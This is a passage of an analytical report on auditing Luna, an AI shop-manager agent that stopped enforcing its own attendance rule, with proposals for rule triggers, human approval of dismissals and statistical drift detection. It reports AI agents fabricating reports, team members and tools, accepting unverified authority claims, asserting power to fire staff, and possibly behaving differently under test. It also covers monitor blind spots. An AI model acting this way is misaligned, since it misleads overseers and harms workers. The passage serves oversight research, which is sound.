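The register should also control who can change a rule. During a vote to name Claudius's new manager, a staff member said their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it without evidence. It then confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that an employee, Mihir, was the actual CEO. The project's overseers had to take back control. An agent that accepts such a claim about a vote would probably also accept a worker's claim that "the owners said the lateness rule is suspended". The software should let Luna propose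 changes but accept an edit to a disciplinary rule only from a named person who has logged in.

Old versions of the rules belong in an archive that the agent doesn't normally search, because an agent that finds both the April and the July version of a handbook may well apply the wrong one. The tests of agent memory systems in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) included questions where a newer fact had replaced an older one. When the answer also required combining several facts, accuracy stayed in single digits.

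### The trigger and the exception log

A file alone would change little, because Luna already had a good handbook and didn't open it. The second part of the system is therefore ordinary software that detects the trigger. It compares each clock-in time with the rota, asks late workers for the reason, and passes their answers to Luna to mark as excused or unexcused. It counts the unexcused cases and, when a worker reaches three in 30 days, opens a task for Luna with the text of the rule, the three dates and the worker's explanations.

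Luna then has to issue the warning, record an exception with a reason, or refer the case to a person. If it does none of these within a day, the software refers the case to a person. The rule therefore can't lapse unnoticed as long as the software works and someone reads the referrals.

According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company already prompts each model once a day to review its aims and recent conduct, which helps staff spot signs of misalignment. It isn't clear whether Luna receives this prompt. Such a prompt gives an agent a chance to think about attendance but doesn't include the rule or the count, so the agent would still have to think of the subject by itself.

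The trigger deals with most of the memory problem because the software supplies the rule each time, even if compaction deleted it or Luna failed to search for it. The trigger also gives Luna a reason to start. Putting the rule at the end of the text, next to the decision, should also help with fading attention.

A summary does less to curb the wish to please, since Luna could receive a perfect one and still write "no worries". Opening the task in a fresh context window would help, because Luna wouldn't be talking to the apologetic worker or have its own earlier friendly replies to imitate. But a fresh window also hides anything Luna promised. If Luna told the worker last week not to worry about being late, the summary must include that message, or Luna will punish the worker for relying on it.

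Luna also needs a log of exceptions, each with the date, the reason and the rule it set aside. When a worker offers an excuse, the software looks up how Luna treated the same excuse before and shows Luna those cases. These decisions gradually clarify what "unexcused" means, and seeing them makes Luna less likely to accept a cancelled train as an excuse from one person and reject it from another. The software should show refusals as well as exceptions, because a model that sees 15 exceptions and no refusals may simply grant another.

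### New models and serious penalties

A change of model needs a separate check. Before the switch, Andon Labs could give the old model 20 stored cases, some of them borderline, and keep its decisions, since the developer may later withdraw that model. The new model would then get the same cases, and where the two disagree, a person would decide which reading is right and write it into the register. Running each case five times on each model, to allow for chance, takes 200 runs. The models' verdicts were split when Andon Labs replayed the July review, which suggests that such disagreements could be large.

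People should also approve serious penalties, such as final warnings, unpaid suspensions and dismissals. *From Hire to Fire* argues that when a machine fires someone, the law must focus on the need for human involvement. California's legislature passed a "No Robo Bosses" bill that would have required human oversight when an employer promotes, demotes, disciplines or fires workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

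An approval step can achieve little if the reviewer shares the agent's weaknesses, as Seymour Cash's track record shows. A person is less likely to share them, but can become careless after approving dozens of sensible recommendations. It would help if the reviewer read the record and wrote down a provisional view before seeing the agent's recommendation. The reviewer would also do well to avoid telling the agent beforehand what answer they expect, something Andon Labs' staff came close to doing in July.

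The agent shouldn't be able to bypass this step. Thirteen days after the shop opened, Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that it could "technically" fire employees, though it would work with them first if performance became an issue. Andon Labs had promised that nobody's livelihood depended on an AI's judgement alone. The register should settle whether Luna can fire employees on its own, and the software should enforce Andon Labs' promise by blocking any dismissal letter that a person hasn't approved.

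### Luna's rule, with dates

Suppose a worker at Andon Market arrives late without an excuse on 2 May, 5 May and 9 May. Under Luna's rule, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days lead to a formal written warning, so a warning is due on 9 May. When the worker is late again on 12 May, the software opens a review, because repeated lateness can also lead to termination under the rule. Luna and a person consider the whole record, and the review could end in dismissal, another warning or no action.

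The published rule leaves several things open, including how many minutes after the hour a worker must arrive to count as late. If the worker arrived two minutes after the hour on 5 May, a strict manager would count it as late, but most people wouldn't. Under Target's eight-minute allowance it wouldn't count, so the worker would have only two late arrivals by 9 May and no warning would be due.

It is also unclear who may excuse a late arrival, or when. Suppose the worker brings a hospital letter on 13 May that explains the lateness on 5 May. If Luna accepts it, the count on 9 May was only two and the warning came too early. The remaining late arrivals are 2, 9 and 12 May, so the one on 12 May should have led to a first warning rather than a review. The software has to recalculate the count whenever an excuse changes, and Luna has to withdraw the original warning.

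The rule also doesn't specify whether the count restarts after a warning. If it does, 12 May is the first late arrival in a new count and doesn't lead to a warning. If it doesn't, 5, 9 and 12 May form another set of three, and the wording seems to call for a second warning. The worker Andon Labs dismissed had 17 late arrivals. If all of them had been unexcused and close enough together, they would have led to five warnings under a restarting count and fifteen under a continuous one.

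Finally, a warning works only once the worker has read it. If Luna emails it on 9 May and the worker opens it on 13 May, the worker was late on 12 May without knowing that the shop had started to enforce the rule. The period after a warning should therefore start on the day the worker confirms receipt.

A complete entry might look like this, with invented answers to the open points:

| Part of the entry | Attendance rule |
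|---|---|
| Trigger | Third unexcused arrival more than five minutes late within 30 days, including the day of the third |
| Evidence | Clock-in time and the worker's explanation |
| Action | Written warning within one day. One more unexcused late arrival within 30 days of receipt opens a review. |
| Exceptions | Illness, family emergency or a transport failure, reported within two days. Protected leave never counts. |
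| Authority | Luna decides on excuses and warnings. A person decides on dismissal. |
| After a warning | The count restarts if 30 days pass without a review |
| Review date | 1 August |

Other answers would be just as reasonable. A shop where one person opens alone might set the limit at zero minutes for that shift and fifteen for all others. Staff need to know the answers before anyone is late, and Luna needs them in writing when it decides.

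### How to revive a dormant rule

A trigger can prevent future lapses, but it can also create a new unfairness if an operator installs it after months of leniency. On its first day, the software might look back over 30 days of tolerated lateness and demand warnings for half the staff. Arbitrators expect an employer to give notice before it enforces a neglected rule again, and their reasoning translates into a short procedure:

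1. Admit that the rule has not been in use.
2. Announce the date on which enforcement will start, and explain exactly what will happen from then on.
3. Apply the rule only to conduct after that date, with every count starting from zero.
4. Apply it to everyone the rule covers, from the same day.

On Monday 1 June, Luna could have written to all staff: "I have not been applying the attendance rule in our handbook. From 15 June I will apply it to everyone. Late arrivals before that date won't count towards a warning." Luna could also have attached the full rule and asked each person to confirm they had read it.

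Admitting the lapse may be the hardest step for an agent to get right. A model asked why it had stopped enforcing a rule could easily give a confident but baseless explanation, so Luna should take the dates from the log and leave out the reasons unless someone has established them. It would be worse to write that lateness "continues to be" a disciplinary matter, which staff would know was untrue.

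Two weeks' notice is a choice rather than a legal standard. It should be long enough for everyone to read the message and change any arrangement that depended on the old leniency, such as taking a later bus. Luna should also honour specific permissions it has already given. If it told someone in May that they could start at 10.15 on 20 June, it shouldn't count that arrival as late. An employer with a union may have to bargain with it before sending such a message.

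This would have delayed Andon Labs very little. The dismissed worker was late 17 times in at most 122 days, or at least once every 7.2 days on average. At that rate, a fresh count from 15 June would have reached three by about 7 July and four by about 14 July. Andon Labs could therefore have held its review in the month it dismissed the worker, with a clear warning on file.

### How to change or drop a rule

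Sometimes the lapse is a sign that the rule was wrong. Perhaps nobody at Andon Market minds if the second person on a shift arrives ten minutes late. In that case Luna should propose a new version of the rule in the register, with the reason and a starting date, and tell the staff once a person has approved it.

Luna shouldn't change a rule while it is deciding a case under that rule, because the rule would then change whenever a worker complained. On 9 May, with a warning due and an unhappy worker writing to it, the easiest solution would be to raise the limit from three late arrivals to four, and the worker may even have a good argument for doing so. Luna can propose the change that day, but it should still decide this case under the old text, either by issuing the warning or by recording an exception.

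The starting date of a rule change needs the most care when the old rule protected workers. If Luna removed the written warning that comes before termination, the change should apply only to lateness that occurs after workers have had reasonable notice. A more generous rule can take effect immediately, and applying it to earlier conduct does little harm if it is done for everyone.

The review date ensures that rules are checked even if nobody proposes to change them. On 1 August, the software would list how often the rule's conditions were met, how often Luna acted, and how often it made an exception. If Luna made an exception in nine cases out of ten for the same reason, that reason belongs in the rule. If the conditions were never met, the rule may be unnecessary.

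### Would triggers make an agent a harsh manager?

The Conversation describes a case that supports the worry about automatic enforcement. A man named Diallo was dismissed by automated systems because his previous manager hadn't renewed his contract on a new computer system. His managers could neither explain the dismissal nor overrule it. The article blames an old-fashioned, badly designed system, and argues that real AI could have saved him.

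The proposed trigger for Luna differs from that system because it opens a task for a decision and doesn't carry out a penalty. If the clock-in tablet fails and records the whole staff as late, Luna or a person can see that the evidence is absurd and close the task. But an operator that approves whatever the software produces could still end up with a case like Diallo's.

Workers also need a way to challenge the software before they are penalised. ClueBot, a program that removes vandalism from Wikipedia articles, was publicly debated for weeks during its approval, according to research summarised by University of Colorado Boulder (2026). At the time, it caught about 70 per cent of the edits that people had identified as vandalism, but it sometimes overruled human contributors. After volunteers objected, its developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to contest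 its judgements. At Andon Market, each worker could see their own count and dispute an entry as soon as it appeared, while they still remember why they were late.

A better objection is that triggers are biased towards whatever is easy to measure. A tablet can record that someone arrived nine minutes late, but not that they stayed late to help a customer or calmed a colleague down. If only lateness produces a task for the manager, a punctual but unpleasant worker will look better than a kind one who is sometimes late. Luna could consider helpful conduct during a review, but only if someone reports it. This problem has no complete fix, but it is a good reason to have a grace period and a mild first penalty.

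Constant measurement can also make a relaxed workplace unpleasant, even without penalties. The employee who called Andon Market his easiest job told Pirate Wires he was more worried about Luna's failure to run the shop profitably than about the firing. He might be less relaxed if a tablet timed his arrival to the second. An operator should collect only the data needed to apply its rules, which for attendance means clock-in times, not continuous camera footage.

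### Should the agent have fewer rules?

The simplest alternative is for the agent to write fewer rules. A model can produce a 40-page handbook in minutes, but every rule in it needs evidence, a trigger and a review. If 20 rules each opened two tasks a week, Luna would have 40 decisions to make each week, and anyone checking them would soon start to skim. Luna also wrote its handbook before it had managed anyone, so it was guessing which rules the shop would need.

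Before adding a rule, Luna should have to name the evidence it would use and confirm that it would impose the penalty the first time someone met the conditions. Rules that fail this test can become advice, which a manager may repeat without having to punish anyone.

But deleting the attendance rule wouldn't have solved the problem. Someone would still have had to decide what to do about a worker who kept arriving late. Without a rule, Luna would have decided case by case, usually while messaging the worker who was apologising, which is when its judgement was weakest. Claudius had few procedures in its first phase, and it gave discounts to almost anyone who pressed for them.

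The handbook update on smartphones would be a better rule to delete. To apply it evenly, Luna would have to examine footage of every quiet moment and decide whether each glance at a screen was for work. Using a phone in an empty shop does the business almost no harm, so Luna could ask staff to put their phones away when a customer comes in.

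## How could an auditor tell that an agent has drifted from its own rules?

Luna broke the attendance rule by not sending warnings to a late worker. Someone who read every message Luna sent between April and July would have found friendly replies to the worker, but perhaps none that looked like a breach. Monitoring usually covers what an agent did, as Goryachev points out, so a reviewer has no record to examine when the agent fails to act.

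Goryachev proposes a report that lists every policy with no enforcement activity over a given period. It would be easy to produce and might have caught this case. But it would also list a rule against theft in a shop where nobody steals, and it would omit a rule that an agent applied once and then neglected for the rest of the period. The attendance rule might have been missing from the list too, because Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals, according to TechFeed, and a simple report could count those entries as activity. An auditor therefore needs to know how often a rule called for action as well as how often the agent acted.

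### Counting the warnings that were due

That number has to come from records the agent doesn't control, such as clock-in times, the rota, payroll or the time of the first sale. Luna's own log left out eleven of the late arrivals. With outside records, the audit has five steps:

1. List every rule and every version of it, with the dates each was in force. A rule register already contains this.
2. Work out from the outside records when each rule called for action. These are the enforcement opportunities.
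3. Match each opportunity to what the agent did. It took the required action, recorded an exception or did neither, which is a lapse.
4. Calculate the enforcement rate for each period, person and model version.
5. Look for the cause of any difference.

The enforcement rate is the number of times the agent acted on a rule, divided by the number of cases where the rule called for action and the agent recorded no exception. If a rule called for ten warnings and the agent sent six, recorded two exceptions and ignored two cases, its enforcement rate is six out of eight, or 75 per cent. The auditor should also report the share of cases recorded as exceptions, because an agent that excuses nearly everyone can still have a perfect enforcement rate. An exception should count only if the agent recorded it at the time.

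The number of opportunities depends on how the rule is read. If the count of late arrivals kept running after each warning, the dismissed worker's 17 late arrivals could have called for as many as 15 warnings. If all 17 were also unexcused, they called for at least seven, because no more than ten late arrivals fit into 122 days without three of them falling within 30 days of each other. If the count restarted after each warning, they could have called for no more than five. An auditor who doesn't know which reading is right should calculate the rate under both.

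An unsent warning also affects later opportunities. A prompt warning might have made the worker punctual, so a lax manager tends to create more opportunities and then miss those too. If the count restarts after each warning, the second warning has no clear due date when the first was never sent. For a rule like this, the auditor can also record how many days late the agent sent each warning, which is useful even if there was only one opportunity.

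The breakdown in the fourth step can change the conclusion completely. In this invented example, a shop replaces its agent's model halfway through the year, and the figures show how many of the due warnings the agent sent:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 14 of 16 (88%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Dan | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Both | 15 of 20 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

The agent treated Carla just as strictly, and Dan just as leniently, under the new model as it had before. The totals make the new model look more lenient, but the overall rate fell only because Dan was late more often in the second half of the year. The agent hasn't drifted, but it has treated the two workers very differently since the start.

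A developer can change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues queried ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An operator should therefore use a fixed version where the developer offers one, and log any change to the surrounding software.

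### How much can small numbers show?

Luna recorded six of 17 late arrivals, or 35 per cent, but this is a very rough estimate of how it tends to behave. The 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty, runs from about 17 to 59 per cent, so Luna might normally record one late arrival in six or more than half of them. The rate also covers only recording, so even 17 out of 17 would not show that Luna had sent any warnings.

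Luna and Mona let 27 late arrivals pass without a formal warning. If these had been independent opportunities, the true enforcement rate would probably be below 10.5 per cent, because an agent that sent warnings at that rate would send none in 27 opportunities only about one time in twenty.

But Luna's rule calls for a warning only at the third late arrival, so the 27 late arrivals gave the agents fewer than 27 opportunities to apply it. If they had only seven opportunities between them, the upper limit rises from 10.5 to about 35 per cent. That is still a poor record for a rule that is supposed to apply every time, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with 27 opportunities.

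The opportunities weren't independent either. Many of them involved the same worker writing to the same agent, and each friendly reply may have made the next one more likely. Kaplan had a similar problem with test questions that each came in six paraphrases. Answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree, so he treated each question as one unit of evidence. An auditor could do the same with workers. This would give realistic error margins at a large employer, but it would leave only two or three units at Andon Market, too few for any useful estimate.

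Comparing one period with another takes even more data. Suppose an agent's enforcement rate falls from 90 per cent to 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall with a conventional test, an auditor needs about 32 opportunities to enforce the rule before the change and 32 after it. The dismissed worker gave Andon Market at most 15 such opportunities in four months.

### Spotting when a habit changes

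Comparing two periods also requires the auditor to guess where one ended and the other began. A cumulative-sum chart, which factories have long used to monitor production lines, avoids this by keeping a running score. In a simple version for an AI manager, the score starts at zero. Each lapse adds three points, and each opportunity the agent handles properly subtracts one, but the score never goes below zero. Someone investigates when it reaches nine.

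With these weights, the score tends to rise only if the agent lapses more than about once in every four opportunities, so occasional lapses cancel out. Suppose an agent lapses on its fourth opportunity and handles the rest of its first ten properly, so its score is back at zero. Over the next six, it lapses, acts, lapses, lapses, acts and lapses. The score moves to 3, 2, 5, 8, 7 and 10, and the chart raises an alarm at the sixteenth opportunity. The agent's overall enforcement rate is still 69 per cent, which might not worry anyone. The chart also helps to date the change, since the score last rose from zero at the eleventh opportunity.

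If the agent lapses 10 per cent of the time and the operator accepts that rate, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 515 opportunities on average. If the lapse rate jumps to 50 per cent while the score is at zero, the alarm comes after eight or nine opportunities on average. Setting the alarm at six points would shorten that to about five, but false alarms would then come about once in 92 opportunities. The right setting depends on what an investigation costs and how much harm a few more lapses would do. (All these averages assume that lapses are independent of each other.)

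If Luna ignored every opportunity, this chart would have raised an alarm at the third. The third opportunity was the worker's fifth late arrival, provided the late arrivals came close enough together and the count kept running. That fifth late arrival happened no later than the eleventh of the 23 shifts. But a shop with three employees hardly needs a chart, because someone can look into it when a warning is a week overdue. The chart is more useful to an employer whose agents handle hundreds of opportunities a month and lapse now and then even when nothing is wrong.

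### Did the agent treat two workers differently?

Suppose an auditor finds that an agent sent one worker five of the six warnings that were due, and another worker only one of six. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives the probability that chance alone would divide the six warnings sent at least this unevenly, in either direction. That probability is about 8 per cent, so by the usual 5 per cent standard, the auditor hasn't shown that the agent treated the two workers differently.

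With twice as many opportunities and the same rates, ten out of 12 against two out of 12, the figure falls from 8 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. A small workplace may never produce that much data, so unfair treatment there can go on indefinitely without becoming statistically significant. An operator who gets a result of 8 per cent should read the 12 cases and ask whether anything in them explains the difference, rather than take the result as reassurance.

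The opposite mistake, seeing unequal treatment where there is none, is easier to make in a larger workplace. An auditor who compares every pair among ten workers makes 45 comparisons, and at the 5 per cent significance level could expect about two apparent cases of unequal treatment even if the agent is perfectly fair. It is better to choose the comparisons in advance, or to test surprising pairs on new data.

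### Replaying a case to find the cause

Once an auditor has found lapses, the logs may show why they happened, for example that the agent never searched for the rule. If the logs don't show the cause, the auditor can replay the situation and change one thing at a time. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) did this with rules that agents lost through compaction. In one scenario, an agent works under a rule against sending email outside the company. After a long stretch of other work, someone asks it to email an outside lawyer.

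None of the seven models broke the rule when it was fully visible. After one round of compaction, they broke the rules in 30 per cent of runs. In the five models Chen examined most closely, agents never broke a rule that was still in the summary, but they broke it in 38 per cent of the runs in which the summary left it out.

Summaries that drop rules may also be worse in other ways, so Chen tested whether the missing rule itself mattered by editing the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rules in 60 per cent of runs when he left the rule out and in none when he put it back. It also followed the rules when given a long, unsummarised text, which suggests that the missing rule caused the violations rather than the length of the text.

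Chen also had one model write the summary and another make the decision. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 per cent of runs when it worked from its own summary, but in 53 per cent when it worked from one written by DeepSeek's model. An auditor who tested only the decision-making model could easily blame the wrong part of the system. If Andon Labs uses a separate model to summarise Luna's history, that model needs testing too.

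Two of Chen's other results are relevant to Luna. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. Luna's threshold of three late arrivals is specific to one organisation. Compaction also raised violations by 45 points for rules stored as a memory entry, but did not affect violations of rules in the system message, which the software preserved.

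All of Chen's rules either prohibited an action or specified how to do a task, and software could detect a violation from the agent's final action. To test an attendance rule in the same way, an auditor has to set a deadline and count a lapse if the agent hasn't sent a warning by then. The replay also has to run until the deadline.

### How many runs are enough?

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a few replays prove little. Andon Labs ran each model three times, but a model that recommends a warning 70 per cent of the time will recommend it in all three runs about 34 per cent of the time.

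To support the claim that an agent follows a rule more than 90 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence, an auditor needs 29 successes in 29 runs. An agent with a true rate of exactly 90 per cent would manage that slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. A test that allows one failure needs 46 runs. The auditor should choose the number of runs beforehand, because an auditor who keeps going until the results look good will eventually pass almost any agent.

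An auditor needs far fewer runs to detect a large effect. If an agent acts in 10 of 20 runs, the 95 per cent range for its true rate is about 30 to 70 per cent. With that range, the auditor can't distinguish an agent that acts half the time from one that acts two-thirds of the time, but can tell that putting the handbook back in view has raised the rate from near zero.

An auditor with a budget for 60 runs will usually learn more by running 20 different cases three times each than by running fewer cases more often, because repeated runs of one case reveal little about others.

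### Matched test cases

A matched pair is two cases that differ in one respect. To find out whether an agent favours charming employees, an auditor can write one attendance record and two excuses that give the same reason, one warm and one curt. Other pairs might change only whether the excuse arrives before or after the shift starts.

Some pairs should have different right answers. Under Luna's rule, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days call for a warning, but two don't. Without pairs like this, an agent that warns everybody would get a perfect score for enforcement. Cases just inside and just outside the limit, such as a third late arrival on day 30 and on day 31, also show whether the agent is counting or only reacting to an impression of unreliability.

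The analysis depends on the pairs in which the decisions differ. Suppose an auditor runs 40 pairs of warm and curt excuses, and the agent makes the same decision in 30 of them. In the other ten, it is harsher on the curt worker nine times. If tone made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. If the split were seven to three, the figure would be about 34 per cent, and the auditor would have little evidence that tone affected the decisions.

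Before trusting these results, the auditor should run some files through the agent twice without changing them. An agent that reaches different decisions on the same file in a quarter of cases has a consistency problem, whether or not it is biased against curt employees. Kaplan calls the equivalent check a null test. He had every model answer every question twice and compared the two sets of answers, so the true difference was zero. On questions about self-interest, his method wrongly indicated a difference in two of 40 comparisons, the number expected from a 5 per cent error rate.

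A replay must also use the same settings the agent had in deployment. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which three-quarters was subtly harmful, then asked whether it would seek more resources or influence than a task needed. When the model reasoned step by step, it did about as well as a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often than that version. An operator might switch reasoning off for routine messages to staff to save money. If its auditor then tests the agent with reasoning on, the test could miss the behaviour that staff see.

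Finally, a model may behave better because it recognises a test. Kaplan found no sign that this had affected his results, but he couldn't rule it out. The questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. Replays built from real shop messages should be harder to recognise than questions written for an exam, but the agent could still recognise them, especially if it notices that the door camera and the till have stopped responding.

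### Andon Labs' oversight agents

Andon Labs was already using language models to monitor its agents before the shop opened. Its *Safety Report* (2025) describes the system behind seven vending machines it ran in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Staff could read nearly all the conversations with customers, but not all of the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to each other.

A set of oversight agents ran in parallel and reported clear cases of misalignment or obviously harmful content as they happened. To save money, each looked at only a short stretch of messages, and the stretches overlapped to keep related messages together. Andon Labs also periodically exported the agents' whole history in much larger pieces and had a reasoning model search them for signs of misbehaviour.

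Andon Labs acknowledges that the main weakness of the oversight agents is that they lack context and often can't check whether an agent is telling the truth. This weakness would make them miss violations of a rule like Luna's. The handbook dates from before the shop had staff, and the three late arrivals that trigger a warning could be spread over four weeks, so a short stretch of messages would rarely contain the rule and all three arrivals. An oversight agent would see an apology and a kind reply, neither of which is harmful.

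The later review is more likely to catch a missed warning, because a large piece of the history might contain both the rule and the late arrivals. But the reviewing model was told to look for misbehaviour in general, so it would have to work out for itself that a warning was due, even though no message mentions one. A list of due warnings compiled from the clock-in records would make this much easier, and ordinary software could then do most of the checking.

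It isn't known whether Andon Labs used the same system at the shop, or whether the system flagged anything about the lateness. The company's 2025 account explains the system but gives no error rates for either stage, so readers can't tell how well it worked. An operator could measure this by removing 20 of the agent's warnings from a copy of the log and counting how many of the gaps the monitor finds.

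False alarms matter as much as misses. Suppose an agent lapses on 50 of 1,000 opportunities, and a monitor catches 70 per cent of the lapses but also flags 5 per cent of the cases the agent handled properly. The monitor would raise 35 correct alarms and about 48 false ones. With most alarms false, the person reading them might soon stop paying attention.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

A monitor that runs on Luna's own model may accept "no worries" as a reply to a late employee, much as Seymour Cash shared Claudius's blind spots. Using a model from another developer helps, though most current models were trained on similar text and in similar ways to be agreeable.

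Kaplan argues that a judge's leniency matters less for detecting change than for judging behaviour at one moment. If a judge is too lenient by the same amount before and after a model update, the leniency cancels out when the auditor compares the two. A lenient judge might therefore detect that an agent has become more lenient since April, but miss that it was already too lenient then. The judge would also miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spot.

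The best protection is to leave as little as possible to a judge. Ordinary software can check whether a worker received a document headed "written warning" by 10 May, but deciding whether a cancelled train excuses a 40-minute delay takes judgement. Chen used software to detect violations in all his runs and needed model judges only to decide whether a rule had survived in a summary. Those judges were much less reliable. In a check with three of them, pairs agreed between 62 and 83 per cent of the time, and one judge was useless because it marked every summary as having dropped the rule.

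### How good are the drift detectors?

Kaplan, unusually, reports how small a change the method can detect. With 30 questions in six paraphrases each, it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of about 3 percentage points in a model that nearly always answers well. For a model that answers well only about 63 per cent of the time, the fall must be roughly 8 to 11 points to have the same chance of being detected. Halving these figures takes four times as many questions. Most of the noise came from variability in the models and very little from the judge, so an auditor should spend money on more test cases before a better judge.

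An overall score can hide drift even when the method is precise. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score for seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same although the scores for some of them changed. An auditor of an AI manager should report each rule separately, because a single compliance figure of 94 per cent might hide an attendance rule that the agent never applies.

Kaplan tested two small models, which he had deliberately altered, by asking them questions in a chat. Research on agents at work is less precise so far, and much of it concerns coding assistants. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) addresses a failure that resembles one explanation of Luna's behaviour, in which the assistant "has the information but does not act on it". Its detector compares each user message with short descriptions of good and bad behaviour, turns the difference into a score, and shows the agent the result before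 it replies. It needs no access to the model's internals, so a small operator could use something similar. But because it scores the user's message rather than what the agent then does, it can warn of a likely lapse but can't confirm one.

*ContextEcho* (2026) tested models from ten organisations after long coding sessions and found that they drifted from their usual helpful-assistant manner. Compaction didn't reliably reset them. The measured size of the drift depended on which model judged it, and the main comparison used one representative session, with two others as a check. The benchmark measures the style of an agent's replies, so it could miss a failure like Luna's, whose style seems to have stayed steady while it ignored its attendance rule.

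*Agent Drift* (2026) simulated 847 workflows and found that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Luna reports making dozens of decisions a day, so by that figure it should have drifted within its first week. But the figure depends on the simulation's assumptions about how drift grows and wasn't measured on any deployed agent, so nobody should use it to decide when to inspect one.

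None of these projects measured how often, over months of real work, an agent stops applying a rule it wrote for itself. An operator that wants an error rate for its own system will have to measure it by planting lapses and repeatedly testing an unchanged agent.

### Why not ask the agent?

Kaplan rejects asking a model about itself as a way to detect drift, because its answer comes from the same parameters that may have changed. This objection applies to the quickest way to audit Luna, which would be to ask whether it has been applying its handbook.

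Andon Labs' vending-machine agents show that an agent's false answers can still be convincing. One of the company's founders complained to an agent that prices seemed to favour other customers. The agent replied that a pricing team reviewed every change, and that the process was "documented and audited regularly". Asked who was on the team, it invented four names. Another agent, running on GPT-5, described a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts for a person to approve. When an Andon Labs employee doubted that the tool existed, the agent gave him a name and a list of inputs for it. It never admitted that it had made the tool up, even after he mentioned a possible shutdown.

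In the case most relevant to an auditor, Lukas Petersson asked an agent for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which didn't exist. The agent sent a link to a supposed PDF, gave an inspection date of 31 July 2025, and summarised the findings, which were favourable. But in its written reasoning, the agent acknowledged several times that it had no such file. Someone who read only the reply might have marked the July inspection as done, but reading the reasoning would have revealed the fabrication at once.

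Andon Labs says that most false statements by its agents are unintentional and that the agents usually correct themselves when challenged. This is more reassuring to a customer than to an auditor, who can challenge only the statements that look suspicious. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), another of its AI-generated incident entries, lists false statements by Luna about its own actions in the store.

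Asking the agent what it did is still useful because its answer tells the auditor what to look for. If Luna claims to have sent three warnings, the auditor can search for them in the outbox, and has to find them there before accepting the claim.

People's recollections need the same check, because accounts conflict on whether anyone formally warned the dismissed worker. A dated copy of the warning, with the worker's confirmation of receipt, would quickly settle the question.

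### When the records are missing

Outside records can also be incomplete or misleading. A clock-in tablet can fail, a worker can clock in for a colleague, and a worker may agree by phone to start late. If the auditor drops every shift without a clock-in time, the enforcement rate could look better than it is, because workers who arrive very late may be the ones who forget to clock in.

When records are missing, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single compliance rate. Suppose the auditor can confirm that a rule called for 20 warnings, of which the agent sent 15, but the records for another five possible cases are missing. The rate is 75 per cent if none of the five called for a warning, 60 per cent if all five did and the agent sent none, and 80 per cent if all five did and the agent sent them all. If the operator finds this range too wide, it needs better records.

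Missing records of the agent are harder to replace. To replay a decision faithfully, an auditor needs the exact text that was in the context window, including any summary, plus the model version and its settings. Much of this is lost unless the software saves it at the time. If the developer has since withdrawn the model, the auditor can still count lapses but may never find out what caused them.

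### What the audit reveals about workers

An audit of Luna's decisions as a manager unavoidably also creates a record of its staff's private lives. To check whether Luna judged excuses fairly, an auditor has to read them, and they may concern a miscarriage, a court date or a child in hospital. The OECD already lists Luna's surveillance of employees as a privacy concern.

An auditor can calculate an enforcement rate with little personal detail, using only clock-in times, the dates of warnings and a short category for each excuse, such as illness or transport. The auditor can then read the full messages for a small sample of cases. Replacing names with numbers helps protect privacy at a large employer, but at Andon Market everyone would still recognize the employee who had been late 17 times.

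To replay a real case on seven models, an operator may have to send a worker's private messages to several other companies. The operator should first rewrite the case with an invented name and a different illness, and check on one model that these changes don't affect the decision. Workers should also know about the audit, and that their employer won't use it to punish them for lateness the agent let pass.
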